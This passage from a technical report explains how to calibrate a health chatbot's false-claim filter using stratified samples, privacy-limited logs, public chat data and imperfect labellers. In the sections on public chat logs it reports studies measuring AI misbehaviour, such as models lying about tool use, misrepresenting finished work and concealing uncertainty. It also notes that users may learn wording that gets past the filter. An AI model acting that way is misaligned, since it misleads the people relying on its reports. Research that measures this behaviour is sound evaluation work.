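$$\frac{0.70}{1/3} = 2.1, \qquad \frac{0.25}{1/3} = 0.75, \qquad \frac{0.05}{1/3} = 0.15.$$

Bhattacharyya and Barber (2024), in *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction*, show how to set a threshold from such a sample. Let $q_k$ be the traffic share of stratum $k$, and let $\hat F_k(t)$ be the share of its labelled answers whose lowest safe cut-off is at or below $t$. The threshold is the weighted quantile

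$$\hat t = \min\Big\{t : \sum_k q_k\, \hat F_k(t) \ge 1-\alpha\Big\}.$$

The next table shows an invented example in which the filter keeps a claim only if enough of five further answers support it. Each percentage is the share of answers with no false claims left after filtering.

| Further answers that must agree | Symptoms | Medicines | Pregnancy | Weighted by traffic | Unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
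| 2 | 92% | 80% | 40% | 86.4% | 70.7% |
| 3 | 96% | 84% | 50% | 90.7% | 76.7% |
| 4 | 98% | 92% | 70% | 95.1% | 86.7% |
| 5 | 99% | 97% | 88% | 98.0% | 94.7% |

For 90% coverage, the weighted calculation requires three answers to agree. Without the weights, the service would require all five to agree and would delete many more true claims. Ignoring the weights can also make a threshold too low. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe how this happens when the over-represented group has lower scores, which pull the unweighted quantile down.

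In Wieczorek's simulations, ignoring the sampling design made coverage too low in one case and too high in another. Wieczorek drew 1,000 samples of about 200 schools each from a list of 6,153 California schools and aimed for 80% coverage. When the samples over-represented middle and high schools, ignoring the design gave about 78% coverage. When larger schools were more likely to be sampled and the quantity to predict was enrolment, ignoring the weights gave about 94%. Accounting for the design brought coverage back to about 80% in both cases.

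Bhattacharyya and Barber prove that the weighted threshold has average coverage of at least

$$1-\alpha-\max_k \frac{q_k}{n_k},$$

where $n_k$ is the number of labels in stratum $k$. The new prompt is exchangeable with the labelled prompts from its own stratum, and swapping it with one of them moves at most $q_k/n_k$ of the total weight. Here the largest such term is 0.70/200, so the possible loss is 0.35 percentage points. Aiming for 90.35% instead of 90% makes up for it.

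The loss grows if the service labels too few answers from a large stratum. With only ten labels for symptoms, the loss could reach 7 points. If a stratum has no labels, the method treats its answers as unsafe at every threshold. Leaving out pregnancy would therefore use up 5 of the 10 points of permitted error.

### What the weights cost

Unequal weights make a sample less informative than its size suggests. A standard measure is the effective sample size,

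$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{600^2}{200\,(2.1^2 + 0.75^2 + 0.15^2)} \approx 360.$$

The 600 weighted labels then give about the same precision as 360 labels from a simple random sample, and the standard deviation of coverage around 90% rises from about 1.2 percentage points to 1.6. This formula assumes that the strata have similar error rates. They don't in the example above, where the stratified sample is about as precise as 600 random labels at the chosen threshold. Still, 360 is a reasonable estimate for planning.

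In return, the service gets better information about pregnancy questions. In this example, half of the filtered answers about pregnancy contain a false claim, even though the overall guarantee of 90% holds. Wieczorek's method for stratified samples calibrates each stratum separately, which guarantees the target in each one. That would require agreement from two answers for symptoms and four for medicines. For pregnancy, even full agreement reaches only 88%, so the service would have to decline those questions or find a better scorer.

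Strata also make the threshold easier to update. If the service defines them with a topic classifier, it can count the shares in each month's log without labelling anything. Suppose that in January the shares move to 55% symptoms, 40% medicines and 5% pregnancy. The service can calculate from the old labels that coverage with three agreeing answers falls to 88.9%, so it needs to require four.

The update assumes that questions within each stratum stay as difficult as before. This may not hold, since January's questions about medicines may concern different medicines from September's. *Predicting Current Outcomes From Historical Survey Data With Weighted Conformal Prediction* (Lee, Jung and Hong, 2026) addresses a similar problem in predicting people's cholesterol today from old waves of an American health survey. The survey had deliberately over-sampled minorities, and the population had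 changed since. In the paper's simulations, methods that adjusted only for group sizes could produce coverage well above or below the target.

### Failures too rare to appear

A calibration sample provides little information about very rare failures. If a failure has probability $p$ per answer, a random sample of $n$ answers contains none with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives $p \approx 3/n$, so if the sample contains no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence.

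If none of 600 labelled answers contains a dangerous dose, the true rate could still be 0.5%, which is 15 dangerous doses a day at 3,000 answers a day. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 labelled answers with no dangerous doses.

Stratifying helps if the service's operator knows where failures can occur. Finding no failures among the 200 pregnancy answers is consistent with a failure rate of up to 1.5% in that stratum, which is only 0.075% of all traffic. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar approach for extreme risks, in which the operator oversamples likely failures and then corrects for the skew. Neither approach finds failures in parts of the traffic that nobody suspected.

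Automatic grading makes far larger samples practical, but even these can be too small for rare behaviour. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Discovering a new kind of misbehaviour takes more cases than measuring a known one. With 700,000 conversations, Williams and colleagues could rule out only new kinds of misbehaviour that occurred in more than about 1 in 35,000 conversations. This assumed that their audit would notice any kind that appeared at least ten times, and that there were no more than ten new kinds to find.

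### What users do after a refusal

Logs from before the service introduced its filter can't show how users react to it. In those logs the assistant always answered, so nobody had a declined question to rephrase. Running the new filter over old prompts shows which ones it would decline, but not what those users would have typed next.

Some users try again after a refusal. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) examines undergraduates' chat logs, in which ChatGPT said it couldn't do something in about 7% of annotated turns. After one such refusal, a student asked for advice instead, received an outline, then asked for a sample response and got one. Another student replied with an insult and left. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) notes that research has paid little attention to how often users meet refusals, so there is no good general figure for how many retry.

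Repeated honest retries raise the chance of a wrong answer, just as repeated deliberate attempts to find a failure do. If each retry has an independent 5% chance of producing a wrong answer, the chance of at least one wrong answer in three retries is $1 - 0.95^3 \approx 14\%$. The real figure could be lower if the system keeps declining for the same reason, or higher if users learn which wording gets past the filter.

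Retries can also push the error rate per prompt above its limit, because they add difficult prompts to the traffic. Suppose the service calibrates on old logs and expects 40 wrong answers per 1,000 prompts, within its limit of 5%. Once live, the filter declines 300 of those prompts, and 200 of the users rephrase. If 12% of the rephrased prompts get a wrong answer, that adds 24, for a total of 64 wrong answers in 1,200 prompts, or 5.3%.

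The problem may be worse when the caller is a program. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested AI agents whose search tool declined to return results for questions they couldn't otherwise answer. Two agents then abstained about four times in five. A third, Search-R1, abstained less than 1% of the time and searched more before answering. Its average number of searches rose from 2.9 to 4.6 in one test and from 3.5 to 5.2 in another. An assistant that serves agents like Search-R1 could receive a burst of retries after every refusal.

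The health service can deal with this by calibrating twice. It sets a provisional threshold from the old logs and turns the filter on for a small random group of users. After a few weeks, it draws the final sample from that group's conversations, which include the retries. If the final threshold is much stricter than the provisional one, it will cause more refusals and retries, so the service should repeat the trial before turning the filter on for everyone.

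## Privacy limits and public substitutes for private logs

A developer can sample only the conversations it still has and is allowed to use. Users, business customers and lawmakers decide which ones those are, often based on what the conversations contain. The remaining log is real traffic, but a bound calibrated on it applies only to the traffic that people were willing or permitted to share.

### What users and contracts withhold

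As of early December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all let consumers keep their ordinary chats out of model improvement. According to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, data sharing is on by default for personal accounts, and turning it off affects only new conversations. Anthropic gave consumers a choice in its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). Turning Anthropic's setting off also withdraws earlier chats from future training, according to *How long do you store my data?* Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, human reviewers may still see chats for safety reasons when the Keep activity setting is off.

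| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private mode, not used to improve models | Temporary chats; OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days | Incognito chats | Temporary chats; Google keeps them for 72 hours |
| When a user deletes an ordinary chat | OpenAI erases it within 30 days, with some exceptions | Anthropic erases it within 30 days | Google keeps chats that people have reviewed for up to three years |
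| Organisations | Outside by default | Under separate commercial terms | May have different terms |

Some business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider keeps no copy of their traffic. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *OpenAI Unveils Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models, Previews Privacy-Preserving Safety System*, reported that OpenAI would offer this for its frontier models to eligible customers. In June 2026, however, Anthropic began keeping 30 days of traffic to its strongest models even for customers with such agreements (Anthropic, *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*). By November it was testing a system that detects misuse without retaining customers' data. Anthropic's *Zero data retention with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is now in beta* (2026) reports that over 100 customers helped develop the system, many in healthcare, finance and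 law. The missing business traffic therefore probably includes many professional questions on which a wrong answer has serious consequences.

A company can have logs of user traffic but not be allowed to use them for calibration. OpenAI keeps records of API traffic (requests that other companies' software sends to its models) for up to 30 days to monitor for abuse. Calibrating an accuracy threshold would be hard to describe as abuse monitoring.

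Short retention also makes it harder to recalibrate after a model change. A service that has to delete prompts after 30 days can't rerun the old ones, so it needs a new sample every time.

Companies may still use some chats from users who have opted out, but these chats are not a random sample. If such a user rates an answer, OpenAI may use the whole conversation, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Google collects up to 24 hours of chats along with a user's feedback. Anthropic may use conversations that its safety systems flag, according to its *Is my data used for model training?* (2026). A developer who samples from everything it may use would therefore see users who opted out only when they liked or disliked an answer enough to rate it, or when a safety system flagged the chat. It is better to include a chat only if the user's sharing setting was on.

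These limits apply mainly to the company that runs the model. A health service that builds its assistant on someone else's model has its own logs, even if the provider keeps none. It needs a lawful basis for using them, but ChatGPT users' settings don't affect which logs it can use.

### The exclusions in OpenAI's simulation

The deployment simulation by Williams and colleagues, which replays logged prompts with a new model, shows how much a careful provider excludes. The right-hand column is a guess at what each exclusion removes.

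| Excluded from the sample | What the sample may lack as a result |
|---|---|
| Users who don't allow model improvement | Questions from people who care more about privacy |
| Temporary chats | One-off questions about health, sex, money or legal trouble |
| OpenAI's employees | Tests of new features |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Work on confidential material |
| API traffic | Requests from other companies' products |
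| Codex | Long programming tasks |
| Conversations with file attachments | Questions about contracts, test results and other documents |

Only the last exclusion was due to a technical limitation. Williams and colleagues say their measured rates best represent this filtered slice of traffic. They checked their forecasts against actual GPT-5.4 rates from the same slice, so the forecasts' accuracy is not evidence about the excluded conversations.

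### What data protection law adds

The purpose limitation rule in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires a company to state why it collects personal data and bars it from reusing the data for an incompatible purpose. The law generally treats later statistical use as compatible if there are safeguards. Calibration might count as statistical use, but a company would have a stronger legal case if it named calibration in its privacy notice before collecting the prompts.

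Google relies on several legal bases to process Gemini users' data in the EU and the UK. It cites its contract with users for answering their prompts, and legitimate interests for improving its services and understanding how people use those services. It asks for consent for some features, such as recognising a user's voice.

Under the GDPR, legitimate interests alone don't justify processing special categories of data, which include health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. A company also needs a specific exception, such as explicit consent. The UK GDPR has the same rule, which affects nearly every prompt the health service receives. The parent who asks about a four-year-old and blood pressure tablets is also disclosing someone else's health data.

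A cautious company might delete prompts in the special categories, such as questions about symptoms or prayer. That may be legally prudent, but it changes the population the calibration set represents, so the set can't support a claim about an assistant that answers those questions.

### Why the missing chats cause bias

People choose a private mode for a reason, so the conversations that remain in the logs are not a random sample. One person may use an ordinary chat to ask for a recipe and a temporary chat to ask about a lump. The companies encourage this. OpenAI asks users not to enter sensitive information that they wouldn't want reviewed, and Google suggests temporary chats to people who don't want reviewers to see their conversations.

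Suppose 14% of an assistant's filtered answers on sensitive subjects contain a false claim, compared with 4% on all other subjects. Suppose also that sensitive subjects make up 10% of the visible traffic and 30% of the hidden traffic.

- Visible error rate: 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 14% = 5%
- Hidden error rate: 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 14% = 7%

Labelling more of the visible prompts would give a more precise estimate of the 5% but would never uncover the 7%. The visible log also can't show the direction of the bias. It could go the other way if, for example, people mostly hid requests for love poems, which contain few checkable facts.

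### How much the unseen share can matter

If a developer can sample a share $v$ of the traffic and the error rate there is at most $\alpha$, the worst possible overall rate is

$$v\,\alpha + (1-v),$$

because every hidden answer could be wrong. With $\alpha = 5\%$ and $v = 70\%$, this comes to 3.5% + 30% = 33.5%. Perfect accuracy on the visible part would still leave 30%. Without an assumption about the hidden part, a claim of "at most 5% overall" is possible only if at least 95% of the traffic is visible.

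A more useful calculation assumes that the hidden error rate is at most $k$ times the 5% limit, since the hidden answers are unlikely to all be wrong. The overall limit is then $\alpha\,(v + k(1-v))$.

| Visible share | Nothing assumed | Hidden rate at most 2 × 5% | Hidden rate at most 4 × 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9.75% | 5.25% | 5.75% |
| 90% | 14.5% | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| 70% | 33.5% | 6.5% | 9.5% |
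| 40% | 62% | 8% | 14% |

The limit depends heavily on the assumption about $k$, which lowers it from 33.5% to 6.5% at 70% visibility. To promise 5% overall with $k = 2$, the developer would have to hold the visible error rate to about 3.8%, which would make the filter delete more true claims.

A developer or an outside researcher could gather some evidence about $k$ by asking people who opted out to donate part of their history, as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella did with paid participants in four countries. Suppose 12 of 200 labelled answers from such donors contain an error. The one-sided 95% upper limit for their error rate is about 9.6%, which gives an overall limit of 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 9.6%, or about 6.4%. This would be much better than a guess, although donors are still volunteers and temporary chats don't appear in the history they would donate.

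### Removing names and removing readers

The most common safeguard is to strip identifying details from a prompt before anybody uses it, as Williams and colleagues did automatically.

Removing personal details can change the question. "My son is 4 and weighs 16 kg, how much paracetamol can he have?" no longer has a definite answer once the age and weight are replaced with placeholders. The effect on questions about people is worse. A program that removes names turns "Who was Zamfir Ralli-Arbore?" into "Who was [name]?", and a model will probably respond by asking for the name. If the program inserts an invented name instead, the model may decline to answer or invent a biography. Either way, the calibration set no longer shows how reliable the model is on questions about obscure people.

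A developer can check whether redacted prompts are good substitutes for the originals without showing anyone the originals. A program inside the secure system answers the original and redacted versions of each prompt, computes the usual support scores and reports only how much the scores differ. If they differ a lot for one kind of prompt, the redacted versions are poor substitutes for prompts of that kind.

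Another approach is to leave the prompts intact but let only software process them. In OpenAI's simulation, GPT-5 graded the responses, and Williams and colleagues published only aggregate rates and statistical comparisons. A program that computes each answer's lowest safe cut-off could likewise label sensitive prompts without anyone reading them. But then nobody could check the grader's accuracy on those prompts. A developer could check it on prompts from people who gave consent, but would have to assume that it is equally accurate on the rest. The GDPR also counts automated reading as processing, so it still requires a legal basis.

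### Counting topics without reading chats

Clio, which Anthropic published in December 2024, lets analysts learn what people use a chatbot for without reading their conversations. A language model summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out identifying details. The system groups similar summaries, and a model names and describes each group. Clio then drops groups with too few people, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information. Analysts see the groups and their sizes.

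The health service would learn from this that, say, 5% of its prompts concern pregnancy, the figure it needs to weight a stratified sample. It couldn't use this to set a threshold, because a topic summary contains none of an answer's claims. Writing new prompts from the descriptions would reproduce the topics but not the spelling mistakes, missing details or false beliefs in real prompts. Rare topics also tend to disappear, because Clio drops small groups.

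Topic counts might still help providers estimate the error rate on hidden traffic. Google states that its Gemini settings don't control the processing of chats to create anonymised data. If a provider's terms allow it to count topics in private chats, it could find that sensitive subjects make up 30% of them rather than 10%. Using the error rates in the earlier example, it could then estimate an error rate of 7% for the hidden chats. This assumes that the model is equally reliable on a sensitive question whether or not the user hid it.

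### Thresholds that don't reveal a single case

Even a published threshold can leak information. In conformal factuality, the threshold is the lowest safe cut-off of one calibration answer, so someone who knew all the other cut-offs might be able to work out that one. Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on such leaks. A randomised procedure is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if removing any one record changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, which is about 2.7 when $\varepsilon = 1$.

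Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Private Prediction Sets*, add this protection to the calibration step. Their procedure sorts the scores into $m$ bins and chooses one bin edge at random as the threshold. An edge is much more likely to be chosen if about the right share of scores lies on each side of it. Since the random choice could come out too low, the procedure aims higher than usual. Instead of a threshold that is high enough for a share $(n+1)(1-\alpha)/n$ of the calibration cases, it aims for

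$$\tilde q = \frac{(n+1)(1-\alpha)}{n(1-\gamma\alpha)} + \frac{2}{\varepsilon n}\log\frac{m}{\gamma\alpha},$$

where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer picks to make $\tilde q$ as small as possible. *Differentially Private Conformal Prediction via Quantile Binary Search* (2025) points out that choosing the number of bins is a difficulty of this method. The choice is easy if the score counts support from five further answers, because then there are only seven possible cut-offs. For $m = 7$, $\varepsilon = 1$ and 90% coverage, the formula gives the following values.

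| Labelled answers | Share to aim for without privacy | With privacy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 91.8% | over 100% |
| 200 | 90.5% | 97.9% |
| 600 | 90.2% | 93.0% |
| 1,000 | 90.1% | 91.9% |
| 5,000 | 90.0% | 90.4% |

With fewer than about 150 labels, the threshold has to be as high as any calibration answer requires, and the filter may delete nearly everything. With 600 labels, the effect of privacy is noticeable but tolerable. In the invented example for the health service, coverage was 90.7% when three further answers had to agree and 95.1% when four had to. With a random sample of 600 that followed this pattern, the filter would require three agreeing answers without privacy and almost certainly four with it.

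Angelopoulos and colleagues found that private calibration reduced performance very little, but they used larger calibration sets, with 5,000 images in one experiment and 30,000 in another. In a test on chest X-rays with 1,000 calibration images, median coverage was 90.4% against a target of 90%. Few teams will label that many chatbot answers by hand. A team could choose a larger $\varepsilon$, and at $\varepsilon = 8$ even 50 labels would work, with a share of 95.9%. But $e^8$ is about 3,000, so the privacy guarantee for people in the sample would be weak.

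Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) agree in *Differentially Private Conformal Prediction* that earlier private methods can be too conservative, and they blame mainly the splitting of data between training and calibration. Their method uses all the data for both. This probably helps chatbot operators less, since they usually start with a model that someone else has already trained.

The guarantee also applies to a single record, and one person may have written several. For someone with ten messages in the sample, the bound weakens from $e^{\varepsilon}$ to $e^{10\varepsilon}$, so the operator should keep one message per person or choose a smaller $\varepsilon$. Privacy loss also adds up across reruns. If the service recalibrates on the same prompts after each of five model updates, at $\varepsilon = 1$ each time, the total $\varepsilon$ is 5.

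Differential privacy limits what outsiders can learn from the threshold, but a person or a program still has to read and label the prompts. It doesn't make excluded conversations available, though it may persuade more people to take part, which would be its main contribution to representativeness.

### Calibrating without moving the logs

Federated conformal prediction is designed for data that several organisations hold but can't pool. Suppose a provider has three business customers, and each labels 200 answers from its own traffic. They send the provider only the lowest safe cut-offs, or a compact summary of them, and the provider computes one threshold for everybody. *Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a threshold at position $\lceil (1-\alpha)(N+K) \rceil$ in the pooled list, where $N$ is the number of labels and $K$ the number of customers.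 For 600 labels, three customers and 90% coverage, that is the 543rd smallest cut-off. A single pooled log of the same size would give the 541st, so the federated threshold is only slightly stricter.

The method assumes that a new case from any customer is exchangeable with that customer's calibration cases, though customers may differ from each other. But as *FedCF* (2025) explains, the guarantee applies to a mixture in which each customer's weight is proportional to its number of labels plus one. Suppose a hospital and two insurers provide 200 labels each, so each counts for a third. If filtered answers contain errors 20% of the time at the hospital and 5% of the time at each insurer, the mixture's error rate is 10%. But if the hospital sends 60% of the traffic, users get an error rate of 14%. Customers therefore need to label in proportion to their traffic, or the provider has to weight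 the scores.

*Multi-Agent Conformal Prediction with Personalized Statistical Validity* (2026) tested a related problem in simulations with eleven data holders, each with 100 calibration cases. Coverage varied widely when holders calibrated on local data alone, and pooling the data without correcting for differences between holders missed the target coverage. *Conformal Prediction for Federated Uncertainty Quantification Under Label Shift* (2023) corrects only for differences in how often each label occurs. It assumes that cases with the same label look alike at every data holder, which is doubtful for a hospital and an insurer, whose wrong answers will concern different things.

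Conformal prediction can also give a guarantee within groups chosen in advance, such as sectors or topics. *Efficient Federated Conformal Prediction with Group-Conditional Guarantee* (Wen, Simeone and Xing, 2026) presents a method in which each data holder sends a central server a short summary of its scores.

For a chatbot provider, this method suits business customers who keep their own logs. These customers would have to label answers by the same rules and pay for the labeling, and they may have little reason to do so unless the provider calibrates a threshold for their traffic in return. For temporary chats, the method would need software that labels each answer automatically, either on the user's device or on the provider's servers before the chat is deleted. This would bring back both the grading problem and the need for permission.

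### Public chat logs

Outside researchers can't see any provider's logs, so they use chats that people agreed to make public. WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M are the best known.

The WildChat team collected conversations by offering free access to ChatGPT models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share machine-learning models. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used a version with a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. LMSYS-Chat-1M also has a million conversations, held with 25 models from April to August 2023. They come from the demonstration site for Vicuna, an open model, and from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare models' answers. Many of those visitors came to test a chatbot rather than because they needed something from it.

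Both groups probably know more about technology than most chatbot users, and they knew that strangers could read what they wrote. Few people would use such a site to ask about a medical worry such as a lump. In Sheahan and Carroll's sample, about 67% of conversations had at most two user turns, and in 3% the user only said hello.

They still found WildChat surprisingly informative. They took about 100,000 random conversations, had five OpenAI models write new final answers, and used GPT-5 to look for 19 kinds of misbehaviour. They then compared the rates with those in OpenAI's own traffic. The predicted rates were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the production rates in 95% of cases, and the correlation was 0.65. In the new answers, GPT-5.1 also used its browser as a calculator about as often as it did in production, even though the original chats were two years older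 than the model.

Errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most connected with agents, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting finished work, as for the other kinds. The exact figure means little because it uses raw ratios, which a rate close to zero can inflate enormously. But it is plausible that errors were larger for these six kinds, because people in 2023 seldom gave a chatbot tools or long tasks.

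Williams and colleagues compared estimates from WildChat with estimates from recent private logs for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for the private logs. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Outsiders also usually can't see a model's reasoning, which helps a grader recognise dishonesty. When Sheahan and Carroll repeated the grading without the reasoning, the average error on the misalignment categories rose from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, and the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. Lacking the reasoning matters less for a bound on false claims, because a labeller can check those claims against outside sources.

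### Whether WildChat is precise enough for a 5% bound

A 2.44-fold error is tolerable for a rare failure. If the estimate from WildChat is 0.1%, the true rate might be 0.24%, and a developer would probably make the same decision either way. But if the estimate is 5%, the same error could mean a true rate of 2% or 12%. Even with the 1.75-fold error from private logs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 9%.

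| | To stay under 5% | To stay under 10% |
|---|---|---|
| If the estimate may be 1.75 times too low | 2.9% | 5.7% |
| If it may be 2.44 times too low | 2.0% | 4.1% |
| If it may be 11 times too low | 0.5% | 0.9% |

The table shows the highest rate an outsider could measure on WildChat and still claim to be under the limit. The last row is the relevant one, because an average error is a weak basis for a safety claim. Few filters will reach 0.5% without deleting most of each answer.

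These factors may not apply to false claims at all. OpenAI's category of fabricated facts covers only cases where the model's own reasoning indicates that the information isn't true, so it excludes misconceptions repeated without any such indication. Ordinary false claims are probably far more common, and an estimate of 20% can't be 11 times too low because the true rate would exceed 100%. But a 5% or 10% bound requires predicting such rates to within a percentage point or two, and no one has shown that WildChat can do this, so it doesn't yet support such a bound.

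Researchers without access to private logs could still run the missing test of whether a threshold set on curated questions works on real user prompts. They could apply it to a current model's answers to a few hundred random WildChat prompts. If there were far more errors than the threshold was meant to allow, that would be strong evidence that curated sets are unsafe for calibration, even though the prompts are old.

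Close agreement between WildChat and OpenAI's production figures would be harder to interpret than disagreement, because both could be wrong in the same way. WildChat's volunteers knew that their chats would be published, and OpenAI's figures come from users who allowed the company to use theirs, so both sources probably contain too few of the questions that people prefer to keep private.

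## Deciding what counts as correct in open-ended conversations

Unlike most benchmark questions, logged prompts don't come with answers, so a labeller has to decide which claims in the model's answers are true before the health service can calibrate on its sample. The bound then applies to errors as defined by the labeller's rules.

### Why logged prompts are harder to label

Without a reference answer, the labeller has to look up each claim, and may need a pharmacist to interpret what they find about a rare drug interaction. Often the prompt doesn't make clear what would count as a right answer. The examples and rules below are invented, but most services will encounter something similar.

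| Prompt | What makes it hard | A workable rule |
|---|---|---|
| "Can I take both together?" | The user named the drugs three messages earlier | Show the labeller everything the model saw |
| "Do I need to see someone about my knee?" | The answer depends on details the user left out | Accept an answer that names the details it depends on |
| "Should I tell my boss about my depression?" | The answer mixes advice with employment law | Check the law and mark the rest as opinion |
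| "Can I get a flu jab yet?" | The answer changes during the year | Judge by the date on which the model answered, and save the source |
| "My sister's blood test says 52, is she diabetic?" | Reviewers may not have permission to read it | Use an automated grader, and check that grader on prompts from people who consented |

Dropping prompts when labellers can't decide whether the answer is correct leaves the error rate uncertain. If the service drops 10% of its sample and finds errors in 5% of the rest, the overall error rate could be anywhere from 4.5% to 14.5%. Counting every undecided answer as an error keeps the bound valid but makes the filter stricter.

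Labelling claim by claim also misses omissions. Suppose an answer contains the claims "Ibuprofen helps with back pain" and "Don't take it with warfarin". If the filter deletes the warning because too few of the resampled answers repeat it, the remaining answer is true but dangerous. The service could also require an answer to be safe as it stands, but a labeller would then have to read every version of the answer that the filter could produce. Mohri and Hashimoto show that one check per claim is enough without that requirement, as long as the merging step neither adds nor drops claims.

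### Accepting claims that nobody can check

In Mohri and Hashimoto's theory, an answer is correct if a chosen body of knowledge implies it. They suggest using Wikipedia pages on the subject, or every fact one can find through Google, as this reference. For a chatbot, the reference also has to include the conversation, because a claim like "Your lease ends in March" can be checked only against the lease the user pasted in.

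Only claims labelled factual or subjective counted as acceptable, so an answer failed if it contained a claim the labeller could neither confirm nor refute, such as "Your surgery probably keeps some same-day appointments free".

A developer might prefer to accept such claims, since many are harmless. This invented example shows how accepting them affects a filter that requires a certain number of further answers to support each claim.

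| Further answers that must agree | Answers with a false claim | Answers with an unverifiable claim but no false one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 12% | 21% |
| 3 | 6% | 8% | 14% |
| 4 | 4% | 5% | 9% |

With a 10% limit, Mohri and Hashimoto's rule requires four agreeing answers. Accepting unverifiable claims lowers the requirement to two, but the bound then covers only claims that the labeller could show to be false. If a third of the answers in the third column contain a falsehood, 13% of all answers do. The service could publish "at most 10%" under either rule, so it has to say which one it used.

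Labellers also need to apply the subjective label carefully, because the filter never has to remove a claim marked subjective. For example, "Swimming is the best exercise for a bad back" sounds like an opinion but is a medical claim. A labeller who marks most advice as subjective will produce a low error rate while checking few claims.

### Labellers who are too strict or too lenient

A labeller who is stricter than the true standard does not break the bound, and the proof that Quach and colleagues give is short. Let $L$ be 1 if the system fails by the true standard and 0 otherwise, and let $\bar L$ be the same loss according to the strict labeller. This labeller never accepts anything that the true standard rejects, so $\bar L \ge L$ for every prompt and every threshold. Calibration keeps the average of $\bar L$ at or below $\alpha$, and therefore

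$$\mathbb{E}[L] \le \mathbb{E}[\bar L] \le \alpha.$$

The same argument applies to a filter. A strict labeller can raise an answer's lowest safe cut-off but never lower it, so the only drawback is that the filter deletes more true claims.

Quach and colleagues give word-for-word agreement with a reference answer as an example of a strict test, and they used something close to it for trivia questions. But for news summaries, they accepted any summary whose word-overlap score with a human-written one was at least 0.35, a cut-off they picked by checking examples. This test isn't reliably strict, because a summary with one wrong figure can share nearly all its words with the human-written one.

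A lenient grader has the opposite effect. Suppose it never rejects a right answer but misses 15% of wrong ones. It then catches only 85% of the errors, so a measured error rate of 5% corresponds to a true rate of

$$\frac{5\%}{0.85} \approx 5.9\%.$$

Real graders also reject some right answers. If this one rejected 2% of them, a measured 5% would correspond to a true rate of about 3.6%, and the bound would be too cautious. Both error rates therefore matter, and you can't work out either one from a single figure for "agreement with humans".

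The 15% miss rate is also an average over all wrong answers, while the errors that get past a filter are the convincing ones. A grader built on a similar model may also accept them as correct. If it misses 40% of them, a measured error rate of 5% means a true rate of 8.3%.

### One set of answers, three labellers

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, kept the questions the same and measured how much the labeller matters. They studied text-to-SQL, in which a model turns a question into a database query in SQL. They used four specialist models and 508 benchmark questions about 19 databases.

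For each question, a model wrote 50 candidate queries, and a program grouped those that returned the same result. The system answered with a query from the largest group and used that group's share of the candidates as the confidence score. The researchers used half of the questions to set an abstention threshold, aiming for wrong answers on at most 10% of all questions, and tested it on the other half. They repeated this for 200 splits.

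The usual labeller runs the model's query and the benchmark's reference query on the one database that comes with the benchmark, and accepts the answer if the results match. It can therefore accept wrong queries whose results match by luck. For example, a query for students with both a cat and a dog might list the first names that appear among both cat owners and dog owners, which can give the wrong result if two students share a name. The stricter labeller requires the results to match on 24 to 59 additional databases.

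When Liu and colleagues calibrated with the lenient labeller, the system's error rate was close to 10% under that labeller's judgments. It was 2.7 to 10.2 percentage points higher under the strict labeller's, across the four models and two ways of splitting the questions. When they used the strict labeller for both calibration and evaluation, the error rate returned to about 10%, but the share of questions answered fell by 14 to 18 percentage points for three of the models.

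That alone would suggest always using the strict labeller. The researchers also had two SQL experts judge every distinct answer from one run of two of the models, 1,028 in all, without seeing either labeller's verdict. The experts agreed with each other on whether the answer was right or wrong in 97.9% of cases. The table shows the error rate of the system calibrated with lenient labels.

| Who judged the answers | XiYan-32B | Kwai-32B |
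|---|---|---|
| Lenient labeller (one database) | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| Strict labeller (many databases) | 13.0% | 20.3% |
| Experts | 20.0% | 17.2% |

The system was meant to have a 10% error rate, but by the experts' judgement it was wrong about twice as often. The strict labeller's error estimate was too low for one model and too high for the other. Quach and colleagues' proof requires a labeller that accepts only correct answers, and the strict labeller did not meet that requirement, although it was stricter than the lenient one. The experts rejected 15–18% of the answers it had accepted, and only about 37% of those it had rejected.

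Many of the labelling mistakes came from the benchmark itself. One reference query searches for a student called "timmothy ward" in lower case, but the database stores the name with capitals, so the query finds nothing and a model that returns the student's phone number is marked wrong. Another reference query sorts fuel economy as text instead of as numbers and picks the wrong car. Liu and colleagues estimate that 17.5% of the questions have a defective reference query. Comparing answers with a faulty reference more thoroughly makes a labeller repeat the reference's errors more reliably.

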